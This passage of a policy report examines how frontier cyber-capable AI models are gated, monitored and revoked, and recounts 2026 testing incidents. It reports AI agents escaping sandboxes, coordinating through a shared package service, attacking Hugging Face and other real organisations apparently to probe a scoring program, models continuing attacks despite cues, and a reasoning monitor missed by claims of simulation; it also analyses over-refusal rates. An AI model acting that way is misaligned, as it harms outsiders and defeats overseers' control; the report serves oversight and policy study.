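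Anthropic ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in showing that its tiers are safe and useful. An outside laboratory could repeat the test with people trying to get past each setting.

### Wrongful refusals

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* gives an example in which Fable 5.1 treated a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk and passed it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the cloud account itself.

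When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards were stricter than it would like and sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users and includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. Security professionals could be blocked far more often. If one session in 50 involved security work and the safeguards interrupted every one of those sessions, only 2% of all sessions would be affected.

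Later figures suggest that many of the blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true and people were making similar requests, more than half of Fable 5.1's security blocks prevented no harm.

Wrongful blocks disrupt long jobs most. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops one legitimate step in 100. A defender who asks a single question will hardly notice, but an agent working through 100 steps has about a 37% chance of finishing without being blocked.

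None of these figures measures how often a model refuses legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's count of blocks doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. OpenAI measured completion rates on requests it chose for being advanced and risky. The public version of Sol refuses 98.5% of them, but most of those refusals may be correct. To measure mistaken refusals, a tester would need to run the same set of real, authorized defensive tasks at each tier. Even a count of refusals would miss answers that were deliberately made less useful.

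The harm from a wrongful refusal depends on what the defender can do next. On Fable, she gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, which may be enough to repair an invoice page but not to examine a browser. If she already has an access tier, she can apply for a higher one and wait. She can also switch to an open-weight model, which won't be as good and isn't monitored by any developer.

### Why monitoring needs stored data

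Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The developer can recognise the attack only if it has kept the earlier versions.

Someone who steals a penetration tester's account may send requests that look just like the tester's. If the developer has a record of her normal work, it might notice that someone is now using the account at night on systems she never worked on before.

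For these reasons, Anthropic began in June to keep requests and answers from all Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It already kept data from consumer accounts, so the change mainly affected businesses with zero data retention. Anthropic does not use the data for training. Its staff cannot normally read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations that automatic systems flag, and a log records each time they do. After 30 days Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and whatever the law requires it to keep.

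Many businesses found this hard to accept. Law firms hold confidential communications with clients, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports. Strict rules may govern who can see this information. A business may also have to tell all its customers and change its contracts before another company can store their data. Security teams have another reason to worry, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems, and a stored collection of those requests would be very useful to a thief.

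### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced a proposed solution in which the customer holds the data while Anthropic's systems check it. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the solution with more than 100 businesses, including some of the largest American banks.

The customer stores its requests and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling period of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

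Alerting the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if an employee has lost control of an account, and its staff can easily ask her whether she was working at three in the morning. Alerts work less well when the customer is misusing the model, because if a dishonest testing firm attacks a server without permission, the alert goes to that same firm.

Smaller organisations may also struggle to use it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to provide the people who deal with the alerts. A large bank already has such a team, but a regional hospital may not, and its alerts could go unread.

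OpenAI has been testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with one important difference. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the requests or answers that triggered it. OpenAI would therefore learn of a possible problem even if the customer preferred to hide it, but would have little information for judging whether the alarm was false.

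In November, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still in a private trial with customers such as Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is generally available, Anthropic lets eligible businesses keep zero data retention on its strongest models. Some of them can also keep it while using the Cyber Verification Program for their own security work. Anthropic has checked these organisations, so the risk of deliberate misuse is probably low. But while the exemption lasts, Anthropic cannot search the past requests of some of the users with the loosest safeguards, and it would have trouble noticing if somebody stole one of their accounts.

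## How restricted access reaches other people

A developer gives permission to people and organisations, but its computers check only accounts and keys, so the people who can use a model are not always those who have permission. On most Anthropic products, staff at an approved company get no extra access until an administrator assigns it to them. In April 2026, members of an online chat group were using Claude Mythos Preview without permission before the US government's cyber-defence agency, CISA, had access to it, according to Tech Brew (2026).

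### Four ways restrictions fail

A stranger may gain access, for instance with a stolen password. An approved user may misuse the model herself, or lend or sell her account. Someone may also steal the model by copying its weights. Developers have four main defences: vetting applicants, securing accounts, monitoring use, and revoking access.

| Failure | Vetting | Account security | Monitoring | Revocation |
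|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets in | Little help, since the stranger never applies | The main defence | May reveal unusual use | Ends the access once somebody notices |
| An approved user misuses the model | Keeps out some dishonest applicants | No help, since the sign-in is genuine | The main defence, though an illegal test can look like a legal one | Ends the access, often after some harm |
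| An approved user passes access on | Favours organisations that supervise their staff | Makes an account harder to share, but she can still relay requests | May reveal that several people are using one account | Ends the access for everyone using the account |
| Someone steals the weights | Helps with the developer's staff and suppliers, not with customers | Protects the accounts of staff who can reach the weights | May catch the copying, but not what happens later | No help |

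A thief with the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, as if the developer had published it.

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Z.ai tried this with Claude Fable's security abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, the successor to its open-weight GLM-5.2. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Z.ai gave up and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. If this account is right, the safeguards protected Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but Z.ai could still learn from models with weaker safeguards.

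### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. They belonged to a private chat channel on Discord for people interested in unreleased AI models.

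One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview worked for a contractor and had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. The group used this person's access and guessed where to find the model with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Mercor had been exposed through a compromised open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

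The case combines two of the failures. Someone with legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems let in people who had none. Vetting Project Glasswing's partners more strictly would not have prevented it, because the group came in through a supplier. The reports describe people using the model where it was already running and do not suggest that anyone copied the weights.

The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and could also access other unreleased Anthropic models. Tom's Hardware adds that the group chose simple tasks to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, monitoring for cyber attacks would have detected little, and it might have worked better to monitor who was using the model.

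A person familiar with the group revealed the access to Bloomberg and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but the evidence that nobody used it for attacks is much weaker, because that claim came from the same source.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's own. It did not confirm the contractor's role, the use of the Mercor data or the number of people involved.

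In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, who called the leak "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. His claim about China is speculation, since the group had help from a contractor, although a government could recruit one too.

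### Protecting accounts and keys

A fake sign-in page can trick a user into typing her password and the code sent to her phone. Phishing-resistant sign-in prevents this by using a passkey or physical security key that works only with the genuine site. It mainly keeps strangers out of users' accounts. Anthropic requires it for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and will require it for Defense Access from 15 December 2026.

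OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) requires similar protection from 1 June for individuals using the company's most permissive security models. The setting turns off passwords, shortens sessions and alerts users to new sign-ins. It also turns off account recovery by email or text message, so an attacker can no longer take over an account just by taking over the user's phone number. But if users lose all their keys, OpenAI's support staff cannot restore the account. Organisations can instead state that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

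From 1 September, OpenAI required individuals with trusted cyber access to keep their passkey on a physical device or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An article from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, argues that this makes a compromised account much harder to resell because nobody can copy the credential. A dishonest user could still sign in and enter requests for someone else.

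Software usually signs in to a model with an API key, a long string of characters. Anyone who copies the key can use the model without a password or a phone. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which criminals stole a victim's key from one of the victim's software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group. The case did not involve Mythos.

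If the seven-day limit for Defense Access had applied to the stolen key, the key would have stopped working within a week of the theft, and after three and a half days on average if the theft came at a random time. The criminals would then have had to steal its replacement to continue.

On 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys for Defense Access altogether. It recommends that customers move to a system in which their software proves its identity and receives temporary credentials. In Anthropic's developer console, customers in the two higher tiers must already turn off API keys. These measures make copied credentials less useful, but an attacker who controls a customer's computer may be able to request new ones.

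### Limiting people and computers

Red Team Access is limited to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, which reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, share an account or lose control of one. In the developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit.

Suppose each user independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 86% with 2,000 users and about 7% with 75. But the 75-user limit applies to each organisation, so a programme with 27 full teams has about 2,000 users and much the same risk as one with no limit and 2,000 users.

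Customers using the developer console must also put the access in a dedicated workspace, a part of the company's account with its own members and settings, rather than in the default workspace. This keeps the permissions away from colleagues who don't need them and from software that serves the company's own customers. The workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements.

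The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices, which make a stolen account harder to use elsewhere. Their limits on outgoing network traffic can stop a program from sending data to an unapproved address, and their background checks may identify an employee with a history of fraud. But these measures can't show whether a trusted employee will later misuse the model.

Anthropic's systems can count users and reject expired keys automatically. The application relies on the organisation's statement that it meets the conditions on devices, traffic limits and background checks. That statement may be false, either because the organisation carelessly assumed it met the conditions or because it lied.

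### Serving customers

A penetration-testing firm has to give clients its results, but it can do so without giving them the model. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each service or product a firm offers. The application must name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility for it.

An approved firm's own staff can use the model for client work, and firms can also apply to Anthropic to offer constrained products. Customers can use these products for defensive work but cannot direct the model or see its raw answers, and Anthropic keeps the data. Both arrangements address the risk that an approved firm will pass its access to customers Anthropic has never checked. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval.

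OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, allow a customer to give access only to its own staff who need it. The customer may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent, and must report suspected misuse immediately. It is responsible for everything done with its credentials, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply. These terms give an established company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they are unlikely to deter a shell company with no assets.

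### What resellers and outside platforms hide

When a customer uses a model through another company, that company may hold the records the developer needs. Amazon Bedrock, for example, which hosts models from several developers, does not yet support human review of requests that automatic checks flag. For now, Anthropic offers its verification programme on Bedrock only to organisations it has exempted from data retention. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

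Unauthorised resellers hide far more from the developer. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. When customers share an account, the developer cannot easily tell which requests came from the same person. A customer can also spread an attack across several accounts so that no single account shows enough of it to look suspicious.

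Banning the accounts one at a time rarely works. Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, spread across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms. When accounts were banned, new ones replaced them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists businesses that supply this trade, including account farms, services that provide phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities.

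Some people don't know which model they are using. According to Anthropic's September report, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. Resellers may also save and sell conversations, so a defender who buys cheap access from one could reveal an unfixed flaw in her software to whoever buys the records.

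All of this concerns ordinary accounts. An account with Red Team Access would presumably be worth more to a reseller, but it would be harder to obtain and share. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a developer can count only the misuse it detects, and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview became public through a journalist.

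### Why admission is not enough

Critics of these programmes can object that approving an organisation doesn't make its own use of the model safe. OpenAI partly accepts this objection in *Request Daybreak Access*, which states that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

A good record does not prove good intentions either. One criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If so, he could have shown an AI developer real evidence of helpful security work.

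Honest organisations can also have the model's output stolen. Suppose a testing firm uses Red Team Access to write an exploit for the dental company's appointment software, then saves it in a folder that all its employees can open. A thief who breaks into the firm can take the exploit without using the model. Phishing-resistant sign-in and user limits protect only the account, so the firm also has to protect the exploit, as it would one written by a person.

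This objection is a better reason to keep checking firms after admitting them than to abandon vetting. Breaking into an approved firm takes an attacker more work than opening an account under a false name, but the developer still needs to notice when the firm's use changes.

### Withdrawing access

An organisation's administrator can remove an employee's access without involving the developer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an organisation's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms let it suspend or end access without a refund, or demand more documents before allowing access to continue.

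Governments can also force a developer to withdraw access. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government directed it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, learned that it could no longer get the access it had been offered.

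Cutting off access can thus be very fast, even for a model with a huge number of users. Finding the right account to close usually takes longer. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. The criminals with the stolen API key had access for about three weeks.

Public examples of developers expelling members of these programmes for misuse are hard to find. OpenAI removed some Daybreak users in the summer, but that followed a fault in its own verification process. Developers have little reason to publicise an expulsion, so the shortage of examples is poor evidence that misuse is rare. Anthropic has said more about ordinary accounts. When it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they don't.

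Revoking a user's access stops new requests, but an exploit already on someone's computer keeps working until the people running the vulnerable software install a patch. Anthropic could warn the software's maker about the flaw, but only if it knows what the user found. If the account had zero data retention, Anthropic would have no stored conversation to check.

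## Access inside laboratories and at testing firms

Internal access means use by the developer's staff, contractors and automated agents, before or separately from a release. Some models never go on sale, so internal access is the only access anyone has to them. Outside testers, such as AISI and the firm Irregular, often get similar access to unreleased models. In the summer of 2026, agents in tests at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI attacked people and organisations that had no part in the tests.

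### Why testers switch off the safeguards

To learn what a model can do, a developer has to remove the classifiers that block attacks, because otherwise an attack may fail only because a classifier stopped it. For example, when Anthropic compared its access tiers, the public safeguards blocked every attempt by Opus 5.5, so that result is almost no evidence of the model's ability.

Testers can switch off some safeguards and keep others. For the tests that went wrong at Irregular, Anthropic had removed its classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse, but the models still had their safety training. In some other tests, Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions, which also lack safety training.

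Employees doing ordinary work can also end up with weaker safeguards than customers have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company is building controls to stop its staff from accidentally running agents with these weaker safeguards.

### The decisions behind a test

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a new model can break into a copy of the dental company's appointment software. Somebody has to make at least six decisions about access before the test begins.

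| Decision | What somebody has to settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether to test a finished product or an experimental version | Nobody may know how an experimental version behaves |
| Safeguards | Which of the classifiers, safety training and monitoring to switch off | The tester may also remove protections for outsiders |
| Network | Whether the agent can reach only the copy, other machines or the internet | A permitted machine may have its own route to the internet |
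| Credentials | Which passwords and keys the agent gets, and whether agents share them | One agent may be able to use or change what another relies on |
| Approval | Who may start, stop and restart the test | The person who sees a warning may not understand it or may lack the authority to act |
| Monitoring | Who or what watches, and whether during the test or afterwards | Nobody may notice a problem until the damage is done |

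A human penetration tester's contract lists the systems she may attack. An agent gets its limits from a prompt, the written instructions at the start of its task, so the developer must also state there which systems are off limits.

Outside testers hold access keys to AI companies' models, which makes them targets for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The key worked only for public models, and METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more useful to the attackers.

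### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, only a small number of employees used that model. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. When a few people can start that many agents, a limit on the number of users, like the 75 allowed under Red Team Access, does little to contain a model.

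OpenAI had permitted the agents to attack their assigned targets without classifiers and to download software packages from an internal service. OpenAI believed the agents could not reach the internet or one another. But the service had its own internet connection, and agents in separate tests shared a copy of it. The agents left messages for each other on the service and exploited flaws in it to get online.

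About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

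The first warnings came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

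According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. People in the company had therefore seen the important signs, but those who could have kept the tests closed had not connected them.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. On 16 July it published a notice without knowing who was responsible, and it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

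OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert about activity in its research network started an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, which it notified. It informed the public the next day, ten days after the break-in began.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring during the investigation. Even so, it clearly should have used such monitoring in a test that ran without classifiers.

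### Irregular's tests for Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic allowed its models to attack fictional companies in an environment that Irregular ran. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed this. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes attacks on three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

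OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the attacks. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

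The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some that had internet access. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable evidence.

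The revision matters for how developers grant access. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a prompt does not reliably restrain a model, and that a tester also needs to block the connection and watch what the model does. If the models had simply been misinformed, a more accurate prompt would have solved most of the problem.

Meta had a similar failure. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes a Meta model entering another company's system after an error gave it internet access. It reports no damage, but the summary is AI-generated, so it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's own account. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) links the case to Irregular and reports that OpenAI models had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations in the firm's tests.

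A developer that hires an outside tester gets an independent opinion, but several developers may hire the same firm. A mistake in that firm's set-up can then affect all of them.

Irregular attributed the failures to "human oversight" (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). In The Record, a professor named Woodward criticised the firm's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. He pointed out that the customers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, not the organisations their models had attacked. He said the statement was probably true but that its position in the firm's report could mislead readers.

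### AISI's runs with internet access

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It had also switched off the developers' security filters to measure the models' full abilities. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that none of the agents broke out of AISI's test environment. They used the connection AISI had given them, but AISI had wrongly expected them to use it only for their assigned task.

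Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two security challenges in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some agents sent malicious files to real people, and some left behind accounts that later agents could use.

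The attempts failed and, as far as the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows, did no harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It published its findings on 4 August, a week after the last run.

AISI began these tests four days after OpenAI revealed what had happened at Hugging Face. It found the problem much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic had, but only after agents had contacted real people.

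### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic restarted its own cyber tests after a short pause. Tests by outside firms on unreleased models stayed closed for several weeks, and Reuters reported on 31 August that they had resumed. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Block internet access by default, and check the block before every evaluation.
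- Keep the keys to the model outside the test environment.
- Before the evaluation, have the model look for a way out under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- Tell the model what it must not do, rather than telling it what it cannot do.
- Monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop the run if it leaves the permitted targets.

Most of these address a specific failure from the summer. The fifth would replace the statement "You do not have internet access", which was false at Irregular, with an instruction not to use the internet, which applies whether or not there is a connection. Confirming that a task has a solution can be hard, because experts can't always tell whether a flaw is exploitable.

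The same post says Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. A customer's penetration test could go wrong in the same way as a laboratory's, because an agent with permission to attack one network may find a route to another.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model may get tools and network connections while it learns. Anthropic added a monitor that looks for attempts to leave the environments. By 31 August most of the paused training had resumed, but a person still had to review some environments.

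Training affects how safely a developer can test the finished model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly. This result supports Anthropic's view that rewarding cheating makes such attacks more likely, but it doesn't show that cheating in training caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

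### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, with safety work to be moved first.

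OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models like Astra, which the company later designated Critical, the requirement covers every use with tools. High-risk jobs can no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

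That is an improvement, but it helps only if the monitor raises a severe alert. The May observations came from employees, so OpenAI's new escalation rules will also have to work for warnings from employees.

### Letting outside investigators in

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a laboratory, with access to its staff and records. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked this way at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They received more than a thousand complete records of agents' reasoning and actions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

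OpenAI decided which dates and questions the team could cover, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. But the team did not examine the first warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but the account of which employees missed which warnings comes only from OpenAI.

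METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting researchers in. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation would face the same conflict. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

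METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR is allowed to see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to give it confidential information. This access could let METR check how warnings were passed on within the company, which it could not do at OpenAI.

Both arrangements began after the damage had been done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is calling on AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. An evaluator already working inside an AI company could read such a log before an outside company was harmed.

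### Whether to limit tests without safeguards

The incidents give developers a strong reason to run fewer tests with safeguards off. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when run with the software and instructions from its public products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three attacks it studied in detail. In this respect, the tests put outsiders at more risk than the public versions did.

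A developer that runs a test thousands of times should expect to see even rare misconduct. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents took unauthorised action in about 8% of runs. If that rate held, a batch of 30 runs would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such action. The models, tasks and types of misconduct differed, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of internet access.

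The reply is that untested abilities would then reach the public. A developer that tested only with classifiers on would not know what they were blocking. Some users will get past the classifiers, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests also need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can miss what they could do.

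This is a good reason to test a model before release, but a weaker defence of what happened at OpenAI, because the experimental model that did most of the damage was never going to be released. OpenAI needed to know what that model could do to its own network, but it could have kept the tests closed for longer after agents took over the package service.

A developer can also switch off the classifiers that block attacks while keeping the controls that confine an agent to its target. If an agent has permission to attack a copy of the dental software, stopping it from contacting Hugging Face does not make the result less accurate. OpenAI could have monitored its agents' reasoning without making ExploitGym easier or harder.

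Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. But Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about, and they may be less reliable on new kinds of incident.

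Tests on the live internet are the hardest to justify, because one action that monitoring misses can harm a stranger. Anthropic currently decides with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted targets. Strict limits make more sense for live-internet tests than for the removal of classifiers, since a sealed and closely watched test can still measure most of what a model can do.

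## Why developers open access early

Testing takes time, and a developer can't sell a model while deciding whether to release it. A developer that opens access a week sooner gains an extra week of sales, but other people bear most of the damage if an attacker misuses the model.

### Rushed and fast decisions

An access decision is rushed if the developer makes it before completing the checks that the developer itself considers necessary, and fast if the developer completes all of those checks in little time.

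Suppose a developer plans to have outside testers attack its classifiers and then to fix the weaknesses they find. If the testing takes four days and the fixes take two, releasing the model on the seventh day is fast but not rushed. Opening access while the testers are still working is rushed, even after months of other tests.

Because the definition uses the developer's own standard, a developer that requires almost no checks can never count as rushing. Outsiders may still think its standard is too low, but that is a separate complaint. A developer can also lower its standard just before a launch and then truthfully say that it completed every check. Outsiders can notice this only if they know what the developer required before the change.

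### What a week of testing is worth

In a hypothetical example, a model could contribute to an attack that does $20 billion of damage. Another week of testing would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point, preventing $200 million of damage on average. The delay would also deprive users of $100 million of benefit, before subtracting what they would pay for the model.

The developer expects to bear only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. It would also lose $50 million in sales during the week.

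| Who decides | Average gain from another week of testing | Loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who counts everyone's gains and losses | $200 million | $100 million | Wait |
| A developer that counts only its own | $20 million | $50 million | Release |

Releasing the model now makes the developer $30 million better off and society as a whole $100 million worse off. The developer's managers could know all these figures and still release it. They would wait only if the company had to bear more than a quarter of the damage.

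More testing isn't always better for society either, because testing usually finds the most serious problems in the first weeks. If another week would reduce the chance of the attack by only 0.3 percentage points, it would prevent $60 million of damage on average but cost users $100 million, so releasing the model without that extra week would be better for society as a whole.

### How competition reduces caution

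A developer that waits can permanently lose customers to a rival that launches first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

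A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

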